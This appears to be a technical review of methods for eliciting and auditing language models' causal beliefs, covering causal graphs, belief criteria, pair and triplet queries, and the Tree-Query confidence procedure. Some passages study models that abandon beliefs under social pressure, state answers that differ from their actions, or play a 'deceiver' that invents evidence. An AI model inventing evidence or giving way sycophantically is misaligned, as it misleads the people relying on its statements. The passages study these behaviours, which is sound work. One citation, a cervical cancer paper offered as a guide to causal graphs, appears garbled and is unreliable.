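# Eliciting and Auditing the Causal Beliefs of Language Models through Structured Queries

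## What is a causal belief, and when does a language model have one?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict text from very large collections of it, which contain many claims about what causes what. A model asked whether exercise leads to weight loss gives a fluent answer, usually with qualifications and sometimes with a list of tips. Such answers are hard to compare across models, or even with the same model's answer an hour later. Researchers have therefore tried structured queries, a planned series of short questions with a fixed form and a limited set of answers. They assemble the answers into a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, sometimes with a strength or confidence score on the arrow. Elicitation is any fixed procedure that turns a model's outputs into a statement of what it believes. Auditing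 means checking whether the answers agree with one another, with the model's internal states, with its decisions and with the world.

In this field, a causal belief is what a model holds about whether one thing would change another, in which direction, and how strongly. "Causal" has an exact meaning here, taken from mathematics developed independently of language models, but the meaning of "belief" is not settled. Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about whether a language model can have beliefs.

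### Three variables and three arrows

Suppose that exercise affects diet (people who take up running start to eat differently) and that both affect weight loss. The causal graph then has three arrows: exercise → diet, exercise → weight loss and diet → weight loss. The graph is acyclic, because no path of arrows leads back to its start. It fits the causal order exercise, diet, weight loss, in which every variable comes after its causes.

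Exercise is a direct cause of weight loss because an arrow runs straight from one to the other. Without that arrow, exercise would still affect weight loss through diet, so it would be an ancestor of weight loss but not a direct cause. A "yes" to "does exercise affect weight loss?" therefore fits both graphs. Whether a cause is direct also depends on which variables are included. If calories burned were added, the arrow from exercise to weight loss might be replaced by a path through calories burned.

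The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about such a system into three levels, called seeing, doing and imagining. An invented example shows why they differ. Half the people in a town exercise. Among those who exercise, 80% eat well, compared with 20% of those who don't. The chance of losing weight is 80% for people who exercise and eat well, 50% for people who do only one, and 20% for people who do neither.

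Seeing means inferring one thing from observing another, written P(weight loss | diet). Among people who eat well, four in five exercise, so 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% of them lose weight. Among those who eat badly, 26% do, a gap of 48 percentage points.

Doing concerns an intervention: someone sets a variable from outside, written do(diet), whatever its usual causes would have made it. Put the whole town on the good diet and half of these people exercise, as before, so 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65% lose weight. Put the whole town on the bad diet and 35% do. The effect of diet is 30 points, and the other 18 points of the observed gap come from exercise, which is a confounder here, a common cause that makes diet and weight loss vary together. The association travels along the path diet ← exercise → weight loss. This is a backdoor path, so called, as *Cervical Cancer Precursors and Hormonal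 Contraceptive Use in HIV-Positive Women* explains in its guide to reading causal graphs, because it starts with an arrow that points into the cause. The calculation closed the path by taking exercisers and non-exercisers separately and then averaging over the town:

P(weight loss | do(diet)) = Σ P(weight loss | diet, exercise) × P(exercise), summed over the values of exercise.

That works only because exercise is on the list. If income affected both diet and weight and nobody had recorded it, income would be a latent confounder, and this sum would give the wrong effect.

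Questions at the level of imagining are about a case that has already happened, such as whether Ana, who ate well and lost weight, would have lost it on the bad diet. The town's percentages can't settle this, because they fit equally well a town where the good diet helps 30 people in every hundred and harms nobody, and one where it helps 40 and harms 10. An answer requires a structural causal model, which specifies how each variable responds to its causes in each individual case (*Causality for Natural Language Processing*, 2025). The levels form a strict hierarchy, in which answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one (*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, 2018). A causal belief, as defined above, is at the level of doing, so a model that has learned only that people on good diets tend to be thinner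 does not yet have one. The answer "diet is linked to weight loss" likewise reports only an association.

Graphs also have consequences for plain observational data. Two variables are conditionally independent when, for someone who already knows a third, neither tells anything more about the other. The method for reading such independences off the arrows is d-separation, and the rules that *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* gives for it cover three shapes, each of which the example produces when it loses one arrow:

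- Without exercise → weight loss, what remains is a chain, exercise → diet → weight loss. Once one knows a person's diet, their exercise habits do not help to predict their weight loss.
- Without diet → weight loss, exercise is the centre of a fork. Diet and weight loss vary together, and stop doing so among people with the same exercise habits.
- Without exercise → diet, two arrows collide at weight loss. Exercise and diet are now unrelated in the town at large, but become related among people who lost weight: anyone there who never exercises probably ate well.

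If every path between two variables contains such a block, the variables are d-separated and should be independent in the data. When all three arrows are present, every pair is directly connected, so no pair can be d-separated and the graph implies no independence. Therefore, no test of independence can contradict an elicited graph that has every possible arrow.

Inferring a graph from data is much less reliable. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* notes that observed relationships usually fit more than one graph. For example, the chain from exercise through diet to weight loss implies the same independence as the reversed chain, from weight loss through diet to exercise. The direction has to come from another source, and what people have written about diet and exercise is an obvious candidate, which explains much of the interest in asking language models.

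### Saying, encoding and acting

"The model believes that diet affects weight loss" can mean that the model answers yes when asked, under a fixed procedure, whether it does. It can also mean that the model encodes this claim in its activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a prompt, where a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on those numbers) may be able to detect it. Or it can mean that the model acts as if diet affects weight loss when it writes meal plans or chooses which experiment to fund.

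A model's stated answer can differ from the answer a probe recovers from its activations. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, gave models prompts about fictional worlds, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe recovered the answer that the prompt supported far more often than the models gave it in their own Yes or No replies. But a model may not use the information a probe finds, and the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies truth, so this result doesn't establish that the activations hold the model's real belief and the stated answer misreports it.

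The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) start from that worry in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They set out four conditions for calling something inside a model belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that the beliefs decoded from the representation be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. True beliefs should help explain why models perform so well, so if the supposed beliefs are inaccurate and performance doesn't suffer, they explain nothing. Testing for accuracy requires settled facts, but on settled facts truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, and a probe might detect one of those instead. An earlier probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did well on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France", but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated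 sentences, its accuracy on common facts fell from above 80% to between 40% and 60%. Causal questions make testing harder because the claims one would want to ask about can be too contested for a test set. For example, Herrmann and Levinstein rule out the claim that most people won't benefit from multivitamins.

Coherence requires that the decoded beliefs not contradict each other, that they survive rephrasing, and that the method extend to combinations of sentences. If a model strongly believes that diet affects weight loss, it should strongly disbelieve the negation, and "weight loss depends on diet" should get the same reading as the original claim. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which claims are true, which is a great practical advantage. For example, a model that strongly believes the number of stars in the Milky Way is even should strongly disbelieve that it is odd,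 and nobody has to count the stars to check this. But because the test doesn't depend on the truth, coherence proves little alone. A method that detected whether most Westerners believe a claim, rather than whether the model does, would also give fairly coherent results.

Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition requires that one way of decoding work across subjects, so that a probe trained on statements about cities also decodes beliefs about diet. They admit that this condition is pragmatic. A model might track truth piecemeal, in which case it would in a sense have beliefs, but nobody could conveniently read them. The evidence they cite is mildly discouraging, since Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found cases where the direction separating true from false differed between positive and negative statements about cities.

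The use condition requires the model to draw on the representation when producing its output. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate it with a thought experiment about a causal belief, that umbrellas help keep people dry. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If we push the activation for that belief towards "false" and the model then recommends a newspaper, the representation helped produce the first recommendation. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that real tests are harder, because what a model does with a belief depends on whatever else drives its output.

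### Is "belief" the right word?

Being built to predict the next word does not seem to rule out having beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this view against the long-standing objection that a language model only predicts the next word, and so does not really know anything. They reply that the objection confuses what a system was built to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains because it helps them reproduce. This argument shows only that models could have beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) reaches a similarly limited conclusion, that neither of two strategies for debunking claims about minds in language models is decisive, in part because both tend to assume their conclusion.

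A more empirical objection is that models give up their claims too easily. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) pressed models to abandon five propositions, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that evolution is true. They used appeals to friendship and general scepticism, never evidence about the proposition itself. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. The newer models held out longer in some cases, but some still reversed or suspended their commitment. We can infer little from these conversations about how often this happens, and Sokol and colleagues conclude only that the propositions did not function as core beliefs under their conditions. Peripheral beliefs that give way under pressure are still beliefs, and most people have many of them.

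The main argument for attributing beliefs to language models is that doing so helps predict what they do. On the interpretationist view, a system has a belief if the hypothesis that it is rational and has that belief predicts its actions well enough. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that behaviour alone would suffice, because models did no long-term planning and bets mean little to a system that cannot collect the winnings. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, nonetheless used only behaviour. They found that a single inferred number, read as a degree of belief, predicted the varied answers and decisions of the most capable models well and those of weaker models much less well. Most of their questions were about hidden facts, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, but one set came close to causal belief by asking which of two experimental conditions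 would produce the higher outcome. The word "belief" therefore seems defensible as a summary of strong models' behaviour, but whether it fits a particular model's view of diet and weight loss has to be tested.

### Stored beliefs and claims in the prompt

A model can get a causal claim from the prompt or from training, which sets its weights (parameters that stay the same across conversations). Suppose a prompt describes a town where people eat so much after exercise that they gain weight, and then asks whether exercise leads to weight loss. The right answer about the town is "no", though the model may have learned in training that exercise does lead to weight loss. Unless the questions specify which source the model should answer from, its answers will mix the two in a way that can't be interpreted.

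When asked about causes in a story, older models often answered about the real world instead. In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) wrote stories with surprising causal chains. In one, a stressful job led to lack of sleep, which led to increased happiness. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, tended to rely on stored knowledge when asked whether one event in such a story caused another. It did much better when it extracted the whole causal graph and the researchers read the answer from that graph.

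Claims in a prompt also tend to be less robust than claims learned in training. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared false facts placed in a prompt with false facts trained into a model through thousands of synthetic documents. Models used both kinds in related tasks. When challenged, they often dropped the prompted facts but mostly kept the trained ones, except for claims that contradicted basic world knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

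But training can shift this boundary. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) studied a small model. At first, when it went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source, and words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in its activations. The researchers then trained the model on documents about thousands of invented facts, putting the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. On simple questions, the model's rate of acting on a new tagged fact without mentioning the tag rose from 0.09 to 0.86, and the internal signs of falsity largely disappeared.

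Even with the prompt held constant, a belief elicited after a long deliberation may belong partly to that run rather than to the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which stretch of reasoning preceded them.

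A model's beliefs about the world are also distinct from the causes of its output, and causal graphs can describe either. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, draw graphs of how a model gets from a text to a prediction, for example from a patient's description, through the concept of light sensitivity, to the label "migraine". The arrow from light sensitivity to migraine means that the concept affects the model's diagnosis, not that the model believes light sensitivity causes migraines, when in fact migraines cause light sensitivity. Similarly, the word "gym" in a prompt might push a model towards predicting weight loss even if the model doesn't believe that gyms make people lose weight.

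### Faithful and false, true and unfaithful

An elicited belief is faithful if it matches what the model encodes or acts on, and true if it matches the world. Neither guarantees the other. Slocum and colleagues trained false facts into a model, including that cakes bake at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F). If that model reports 450 °F and also writes it into the code for a smart oven, its report is faithful but false. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note that a decision maker can sincerely hold inaccurate beliefs, while a language model may state probabilities other than those governing its decisions, perhaps because later training has distorted how it talks. A model might learn to answer "yes, diet affects weight loss" because raters like that answer, yet produce the same weight-loss plan whatever the client eats. Clinical trials would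 support its answer, but checking the answer against them would not show how the model will advise anyone.

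## Which questions draw out a causal graph, and how many are needed?

The least restrictive way to find out what a model believes about causes is to let it write at length and look for patterns in the text. Kameyama, Kato and colleagues (2026) do this in five steps in *Causality Elicitation from Large Language Models*. They first ask a model to analyze a topic, such as how Donald Trump's deal-making could affect Japan's economy after 2026, and repeat the request until they have 100 documents. A model then lists the events in each document. Because the same event can appear under many names ("maintain or expand tariffs", "protectionism intensifies"), software next groups the phrases by similarity of meaning into at most 30 clusters, and a model names each cluster. Without this step, as *ACCESS* (2025) points out, statistical methods treat differently worded mentions of one event as separate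 variables. The fourth step produces a table with a row for each document and a column for each event, with a 1 wherever the document mentions the event. Finally, causal discovery algorithms, which infer arrows from patterns of dependence in data, process the table as though the documents were 100 observations of the world.

The main algorithm, PC, starts with a link between every two events. It removes a link when the two events are independent, or conditionally independent given some of the others, and then orients as many of the remaining links as it can. For Japan, the resulting graph included a sensible chain: American technology restrictions lead to more local sourcing in US defence procurement, which leads to Japanese investment in the US car industry. But one of its 30 variables, "Monitor U.S. policy changes and economic actions through 2028", is advice to the reader, and the graph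 shows it as an effect of export controls.

That oddity arises because an arrow means that two events tend to appear in the same generated documents, after allowing for the other events. Kameyama and colleagues describe the arrows as mainly reflecting this conditional co-occurrence. The model's answers to direct causal questions can be quite different. The prompt includes an instruction to keep in mind what causes what, so the documents presumably contain explicit causal claims, but the table keeps only the events, not the sentences that connected them.

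Suppose the topic were weight loss and every document mentioned both exercise and diet. Their columns would contain only ones, and the procedure deletes such columns because they carry no statistical information. The graph would therefore omit the causes that the model always names. Or suppose the cause given were bad diet in half the documents and lack of exercise in the other half. The two events would be strongly negatively correlated, and the algorithm might link them, though no document contained a claim that either affects the other.

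The method can also produce false links by chance. Thirty events make 435 pairs, and at the threshold in the reference implementation, about one in ten unrelated pairs would appear dependent in a single test. PC's further tests remove some of these false links, but Kameyama and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs checks on whether repeated runs give the same graph. The method seems most useful for finding which variables a model mentions unprompted, since every structured method below needs a list of variables to start from.

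### Asking for the graph itself

A more direct approach is to ask the model for the graph's arrows. The best evidence that this can change the answers comes from Yamin and colleagues' experiments with stories. Some of the stories chained together sentences from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims extracted from the web. A few of these chains clashed with the model's stored knowledge, for instance by leading from streambank erosion to higher prices. Asked directly about such cause-effect pairs, the model was right 52.1% of the time, and reasoning step by step raised this only to 57.6%. When the researchers had the model write out the whole graph and read the answer off it, accuracy was 93.2%. Where story and stored knowledge agreed, accuracy rose only from 90.9% to 97.9%.

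The same remedy worked for another error. When a story ran from the final effect back to the first cause, the model tended to take whichever event was mentioned earlier as the cause. But the graphs it extracted from these stories were as accurate as those from stories told in the usual order.

This advantage disappeared when the researchers asked again and gave the model both its own graph and the story. Yamin and colleagues conjecture that drawing the graph forces the model to work through the whole text, and that providing the text again brings back the shortcut. Further answers should therefore be computed mechanically from the elicited graph rather than by asking the model again. The experiment is limited evidence about stored beliefs, though, because the stories contained the causal claims and the model only had to extract them. When given only a list of variable names, the model has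 to supply the claims itself.

### Four ways to ask

Researchers who start from a list of variables usually ask one of four kinds of question. The sample questions below are shortened and adapted to the example of exercise, diet and weight loss.

| Form | Sample question | Calls for n variables | n = 10 | n = 221 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | Here are all the variables. List every pair in which the first directly causes the second. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
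| Breadth-first expansion | Nothing on the list affects exercise. So far we have exercise → diet. Which variables does diet affect? | up to n + 1 | 11 | 222 |
| Pairs | Which is most likely: changing exercise changes diet, changing diet changes exercise, or neither? | n(n − 1)/2 | 45 | 24,310 |
| Triplets | Draw the causal arrows among exercise, diet and weight loss, without any cycles. | n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 | 120 | 1,774,630 |

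The whole-graph question puts all the variables in one prompt. Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, use a cautious variant that asks the model to list the directions that must hold and those that cannot, so it can leave out the remaining pairs. They say a single call is practical because recent models accept much longer prompts, over a million tokens (word fragments) in one case.

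Pair questions are the oldest form and the easiest to check, since each answer is one of three options. But the number of calls grows with the square of the number of variables. *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Jiralerspong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced breadth-first expansion to avoid this, asking for all the effects of one variable at a time. The model first names the variables that nothing else on the list affects, here exercise. A program then asks what exercise affects. The model might answer diet and weight loss, which the program adds to a queue. The program next asks what diet affects, and continues until the queue is empty. It discards any arrow that would close a cycle, such as one from weight loss to exercise if the model gave that answer at the last step.

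The final graph is always acyclic because the program deletes contradictions, so the lack of cycles isn't evidence that the model is consistent. The program also keeps whichever arrow came first, so an early mistake can exclude a later correct answer. Each prompt includes the arrows found so far, so the answers aren't independent. An auditor would want to see the discarded arrows as well as the graph.

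Jiralerspong and colleagues tested GPT-4 on graphs built by human experts. On Asia, a graph of lung disease with 8 variables and 8 arrows, GPT-4 proposed 20 arrows with pair questions, 7 of them correct, and 7 with breadth-first expansion, all correct. On Child, a graph of heart disease in newborns with 20 variables and 25 arrows, it proposed 61 arrows with pair questions, about 10 of them correct, and 27 with breadth-first expansion, 12 of them correct.

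The largest graph, on nerve pain, had 221 variables and 770 arrows, which made asking about every pair impractical. Breadth-first expansion proposed 331 arrows, of which 58% were right, but these correct arrows were only a quarter of the true ones. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025) observes that the method still spends many of its queries on uninformative pairs.

### Why pair questions give too many arrows

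Even a respondent who knew everything would propose too many arrows if asked only about pairs, because whether a cause is direct depends on which other variables are listed. *Causal Order* (Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of smoking, which causes respiratory disease by damaging the lungs. A respondent asked only whether smoking causes the disease correctly says yes, but if lung damage is also on the list, an arrow straight from smoking to the disease is wrong.

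If ten variables form a single chain, each causing the next, the true graph has 9 arrows. But in all 45 pairs the earlier variable affects the later one, so correct answers to the pair questions produce a graph with 36 surplus arrows. In general, Vashishtha and colleagues show that the surplus is the number of each variable's descendants (everything it affects, directly or not) minus the number of its direct effects, summed over all variables.

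Researchers usually score elicited graphs by structural Hamming distance, the number of arrows that must be added, deleted or reversed to turn one graph into another. By that measure, the perfect respondent's graph is 36 errors away from the true graph, and someone comparing the two might wrongly conclude that the respondent knew very little about the subject. The errors come from treating claims about ancestors as claims about direct causes.

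### Eliciting an order instead

Vashishtha and colleagues propose eliciting only the causal order of the variables instead of the full graph. Smoking comes before respiratory disease in that order whether or not lung damage is among the variables. They prove that a graph built from a perfect respondent's answers about pairs of variables always gives a correct order, even when many of its arrows are wrong.

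A correct order is also enough for one of the main uses of a causal graph, estimating the effect of an intervention from observational data. To do this, we adjust for every variable that comes before the treatment (the variable whose effect we want). Nothing that the treatment affects can come before it, so the adjustment never removes part of the effect. All of the treatment's direct causes come before it, and every backdoor path enters the treatment through one of them, so the adjustment also blocks every backdoor path.

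In the invented town from the earlier example, adjusting for exercise gave the effect of diet as 30 percentage points. If a model wrongly put diet before exercise, we would adjust for nothing and get 48 points. We would also underestimate the effect of exercise. Its true size is 48 points, part of which works through diet, but we would adjust for diet and report only 30.

All this assumes no latent confounder, because ordering the listed variables cannot correct for one that is missing. Vashishtha and colleagues note that adjusting for every variable that precedes the treatment is common in medicine and the social sciences, but that it can occasionally add bias when some variables are unlisted.

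Topological divergence scores an order by counting the true arrows that run against it. It tracks errors in estimated effects better than Hamming distance does. In one test on Cancer, a graph with five variables, the estimated effect stayed exact when the Hamming distance rose from 0 to 4 but the order remained correct. With the Hamming distance held at 2, raising the topological divergence from 0 to 2 increased the error from 0 to 0.5.

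However, an order contains less information than a set of causal beliefs. Putting exercise before diet rules out an effect of diet on exercise, but it doesn't imply that exercise affects diet, because the order also has to rank unrelated variables. For an audit of a model's beliefs, the individual answers used to build the order matter more than the order.

### Building the order from triplets

A language model's answers about pairs of variables often contradict one another. A model may answer that A affects B, B affects C and C affects A, which leaves the variables with no causal order. Vashishtha and colleagues therefore ask about three variables at a time and instruct the model to avoid cycles among them. Each pair of n variables appears in n − 2 triplets, so with ten variables the model gives eight answers about a pair such as exercise and diet, each alongside a different third variable.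 A majority vote decides between an arrow one way, an arrow the other way and no arrow, and a stronger model breaks ties. If the merged graph still has cycles, the method removes arrows on which the votes were most evenly split. It then derives the causal order from the resulting graph.

They also give a theoretical reason for preferring triplets. Suppose a model errs on any pair with probability ε, and is equally likely to choose either wrong option. If it has already answered correctly that B affects C and C affects A, then an arrow from A to B would close a cycle, so that wrong option is ruled out. The chance of error on the last pair then falls from ε to ε/(2 − ε), for example from 20% to 11%. But if one of the earlier answers was wrong, the ban on cycles can exclude the correct option and make an error certain.

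Vashishtha and colleagues claim to prove that the gain outweighs the loss on average, but their sum appears to undercount the cases in which the ban excludes nothing. If each of the 25 possible acyclic graphs on three variables gets equal weight, as their proposition specifies, the average error for small ε is about 1.08ε, slightly worse than for a single pair question. The case for triplets then depends on the voting and the experiments.

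The experiments favour triplets, mainly on the larger graphs. With GPT-3.5, pair questions about Child produced a graph with more than 3,000 cycles and a Hamming distance of 177. Triplets, with GPT-4 breaking the ties, produced no cycles and a distance of 28, and the resulting order contradicted only one of the 25 true arrows. Fifteen human annotators without training in causality produced cycles on two of four small graphs when asked about pairs and none when asked about triplets, though here the researchers settled tied votes by consulting the true graph.

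On a 22-variable part of the nerve pain graph, triplet prompts cut the distance to the true graph from 212 to 24, but left 13 variables without any arrow. A fuller pair prompt came slightly closer to the true graph than triplet prompts did for Covid-19 (a distance of 27 against 30) and Alzheimer's disease (26 against 28).

Vashishtha and colleagues also report that small models asked about triplets outperform GPT-4 asked about pairs. On the Child graph, that holds for cycles and Hamming distance, but the small models' orders were poor. The order from Microsoft's Phi-3 contradicted 17 of the 25 true arrows, and the order from Meta's Llama 3 8B contradicted 12. A random ranking would contradict 12 or 13 on average. Removing cycles guarantees that an order exists, but these results show that the order can still be wrong.

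### Do more questions give a better graph?

Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025), in *CausalGraphBench*, compared the methods on 35 expert-built graphs and found that those with the most calls did worst. They scored each method by the Hamming distance divided by the number of true arrows, counting a reversed arrow as two errors. Pairs and triplets were too expensive for large graphs, so they tried these only on the ten graphs with up to 10 variables. On those ten, GPT-4o made 0.65 errors per true arrow when asked for the whole graph at once, 1.16 with breadth-first expansion, 1.67 with pairs and 2.02 with triplets. The methods ranked in the same order with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

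Some of the whole-graph method's lead came from two graphs that GPT-4o had evidently memorised, but the method's error on the other eight was still only 0.80. Elaborate additions to the whole-graph question helped little. Asking the model in a second call to remove wrong arrows left the score at 0.66, and a panel of three simulated experts who voted on each arrow scored 0.80.

These scores seem less impressive when compared with a blank graph, which scores exactly 1 because it misses every true arrow and invents none. When asked for the whole graph in a single question, GPT-4o also averaged 1.0 across all 35 graphs. Hamming distance penalises blank graphs only lightly because most pairs of variables have no arrow between them, a problem that Jiralerspong and colleagues also describe. Still, an elicited graph that is no closer to the truth than a blank one is a weak basis for conclusions about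 the world, whichever question produced it.

Babakov and colleagues suggest that very specific questions lead a model to overrate the link between the few variables it is asked about and to ignore the rest of the graph. GPT-4o's errors fit this explanation. When asked about pairs of variables, it missed only 18% of the true arrows but added 1.49 false arrows for each true one. When asked about the whole graph, it missed 39% of the true arrows but added only 0.26 false arrows for each true one.

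But the argument in *Causal Order* predicts the same pattern, because a well-informed respondent who is asked about ancestors and graded on direct causes will miss few arrows and add many. The prompts make this explanation plausible. The whole-graph prompt requires direct causes and lists all the variables, whereas the pair prompt is about whether changing one factor will change another and doesn't list the rest. Counting how many of the surplus arrows run from a cause to an indirect effect would help separate the two explanations.

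The benchmark is therefore strong evidence against using pairs and triplets to elicit arrows, but much weaker evidence against using them to elicit an order, which it didn't score. The studies also disagree about whether triplets or breadth-first expansion is more accurate. Vashishtha and colleagues found triplets more accurate on both Hamming distance and topological divergence, while Babakov and colleagues found the reverse. Differences in implementation may explain this. Babakov and colleagues acknowledge that they used a basic version of the pair method and may have misread some details of other people's methods. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

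### When to split the question

Whether to split a question depends mostly on whether the smaller question still has a definite answer. A model can be asked whether exercise affects weight loss at all without mentioning other variables. But whether exercise affects weight loss directly depends on which other variables are included, and the answer changes when calories burned is added. A question about direct causes therefore has to include all the variables, as does any conditional independence query used to determine whether a cause is direct.

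Restoring the context helps. When Vashishtha and colleagues added the names of all the variables to each pair question, along with worked examples and a request for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5's distance from the true graph fell from 177 to 138 on Child and from 212 to 64 on the nerve pain variables. They made these changes together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the variable names.

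Context also matters when the relevant effect is unusual. Feng, Qu and colleagues, in *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, found that models whose training text is open to inspection are good at recognising causal relations that occur often in that text. A bare question about exercise and weight loss is likely to draw out the common answer, even if the researcher meant elite swimmers or patients recovering from surgery. Splitting such a problem into pairs means repeating the description of the population in all 45 questions.

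There are still good reasons to split the graph across several questions. The length of a single answer is limited, and Babakov and colleagues found that even the larger models sometimes failed to finish listing the arrows of a big graph. Small models also gain less from having everything in one prompt. Llama 3.1 8B scored nearly the same with the whole graph (1.68) as with pairs (1.76), although the panel of simulated experts brought its score down to 0.70.

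For auditing, the strongest reason to ask separate questions is that their answers can disagree. A single whole-graph answer gives one answer about exercise and diet, with no sign of how firm it is. The eight triplets that include the pair give eight answers, and a vote of eight to nothing suggests a steadier belief than a vote of five to three. Tree-Query goes further and breaks the question about a pair into a fixed tree of smaller questions. Repeating the whole-graph question eight times for ten variables takes 8 calls, compared with 120 for the triplets, but it shows only whether the model gives the same answer to the same prompt. The triplets also show whether its answer about exercise and diet changes with the third variable in the question.

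## How does a fixed tree of small causal questions work?

Tree-Query, a method published in January 2026, replaces the single question about a pair of variables with a short sequence of yes-or-no questions. Other pair methods go straight to the question of whether, for example, diet affects weight loss. Tree-Query starts with questions about other things that could make the two vary together and ends with the direction of the effect. It uses no data, only a list of variable names and a language model.

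With exercise also on the list, the four questions about diet and weight loss are:

1. Is there a backdoor path between them? The right answer is yes, because exercise affects both.
2. Are they independent? If there is a backdoor path, this question is meant to be about what remains once the path is blocked, for instance among people with the same exercise habits.
3. Is there a latent confounder, such as income?
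4. Does diet affect weight loss, or does weight loss affect diet?

A program turns the answers into one of four verdicts: diet and weight loss are independent, a hidden common cause links them (written diet ↔ weight loss), diet affects weight loss, or weight loss affects diet. Anyone who disputes the verdict can look for the question the model got wrong, which they couldn't do if the model gave only a single answer about the pair.

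Some ordinary cases don't fit these verdicts. If exercise affects weight loss only by changing people's diets, the two are not independent, they have no hidden common cause, and weight loss does not affect exercise. The only verdict left is an arrow from exercise to weight loss, so Tree-Query can add the same extra arrows as other pair methods. Tree-Query also has no verdict for a pair in which one variable affects the other and a hidden common cause affects both.

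The answer to the backdoor question determines which of two branches the later questions follow, "after block" or "no backdoor". The printed algorithm passes the same arguments to the questions in both branches, and the appendix doesn't explain how the questions differ. Its prompt template has slots for the question, the two variables, the full list of variables and the type of expert, but none for the path to treat as blocked. The question's wording could specify that path, but the appendix's only worked example is a backdoor question about ice cream sales and drownings, so it doesn't show how an "after block" question is worded.

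This matters most where Tree-Query should be most useful. Suppose diet had no effect on weight loss, and exercise alone made them vary together. Diet and weight loss would be independent among people with the same exercise habits, and the tree would correctly end there. But if the prompt doesn't mention the blocking, a well-informed model will answer that they are dependent. Because exercise is on the list, the model will also answer that there is no latent confounder, and the program will then draw a false arrow.

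### A panel made of one model

For each question, the program prompts the same model several times, each time as a different expert. The appendix has prompts for seven experts, in graph theory, statistics, domain knowledge, counterfactuals, timing, mechanisms and robustness. Each prompt describes the expert's specialty and lists four steps to follow. For example, the timing expert checks that the cause comes before the effect, and the mechanism expert looks for intermediate steps between them. Every expert must end with a plain yes or no, and the program takes the majority answer.

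The roles may change which considerations the model weighs, but they give it no new information. The statistics expert is instructed to assess the correlation between the variables and analyse its statistical significance, but it has no data to analyse, so the model can only recall or guess what studies have found.

### Confidence under challenge

To measure how firm an answer is, the program repeats the panel's vote and records p, the share of votes for the more common answer. It then has the model write counter-arguments in three personas. A contrarian attacks the reasoning, a deceiver cites evidence and may invent it, and a "hater" uses emotional language. Each counter-argument supports the opposite of the answer it responds to. The panel sees its earlier answer and the counter-argument, and votes again. If pⱼ is the share of votes for the original majority answer after challenge j, the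 confidence score is

c = (2p − 1) × (1 − the average of |pⱼ − p| / p).

The first factor is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The second reduces the score according to how much the challenges change the vote.

Suppose nine of ten votes agree that diet affects weight loss, and eight, seven and six still do after the three challenges. The first factor is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. The share that agrees falls by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, an average of 0.2, so the second factor is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or about 0.78. Multiplying the two factors gives a confidence of about 0.62.

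The formula also lowers confidence when a challenge strengthens agreement. If all ten votes agreed after every challenge, the confidence would be 0.71, the same as if agreement had dropped to eight each time. If the challenges had changed nothing, it would have been 0.8. Challenges can easily strengthen agreement, because the one dissenting vote gets a counter-argument in favour of the majority's answer. The Tree-Query paper describes |pⱼ − p| as a Wasserstein distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For a yes-or-no answer, this is the size of the change in the vote, regardless of direction. Changes in opposite directions also cancel out, so if one "yes" became "no" and one "no" became "yes", the score would show perfect stability.

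Another problem with the algorithm as printed is that it returns the answer from a single initial vote but calculates the confidence for the majority answer in the repeated votes that follow. In the example, about one vote in ten is "no". If the initial vote were "no", the program would return "no" with the 0.62 confidence it had calculated for "yes".

The score therefore measures how stable an answer is, not how likely it is to be true. A model that firmly holds a popular misconception would get a high score for it. A low score doesn't always mean a weak belief either, since a reasonable person might also change their mind after reading about a convincing but invented study. A later section considers when changing an answer under pressure counts as sycophancy.

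### From answers to an arrow

The decision rule combines the answers using a confidence threshold. If the answer about the backdoor path reaches the threshold, the rule follows only the matching branch. Otherwise, it follows both. Within a branch, a confident "independent" or a confident "yes" to the question about a latent confounder ends the search. Otherwise, the rule adds the answers about direction to its candidates. It then returns the candidate with the highest confidence.

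But the model may answer that the variables are dependent and unconfounded, and also that neither affects the other. The rule then overturns the less confident of the two denials and adds the arrow that it ruled out, with a confidence of one minus the denial's.

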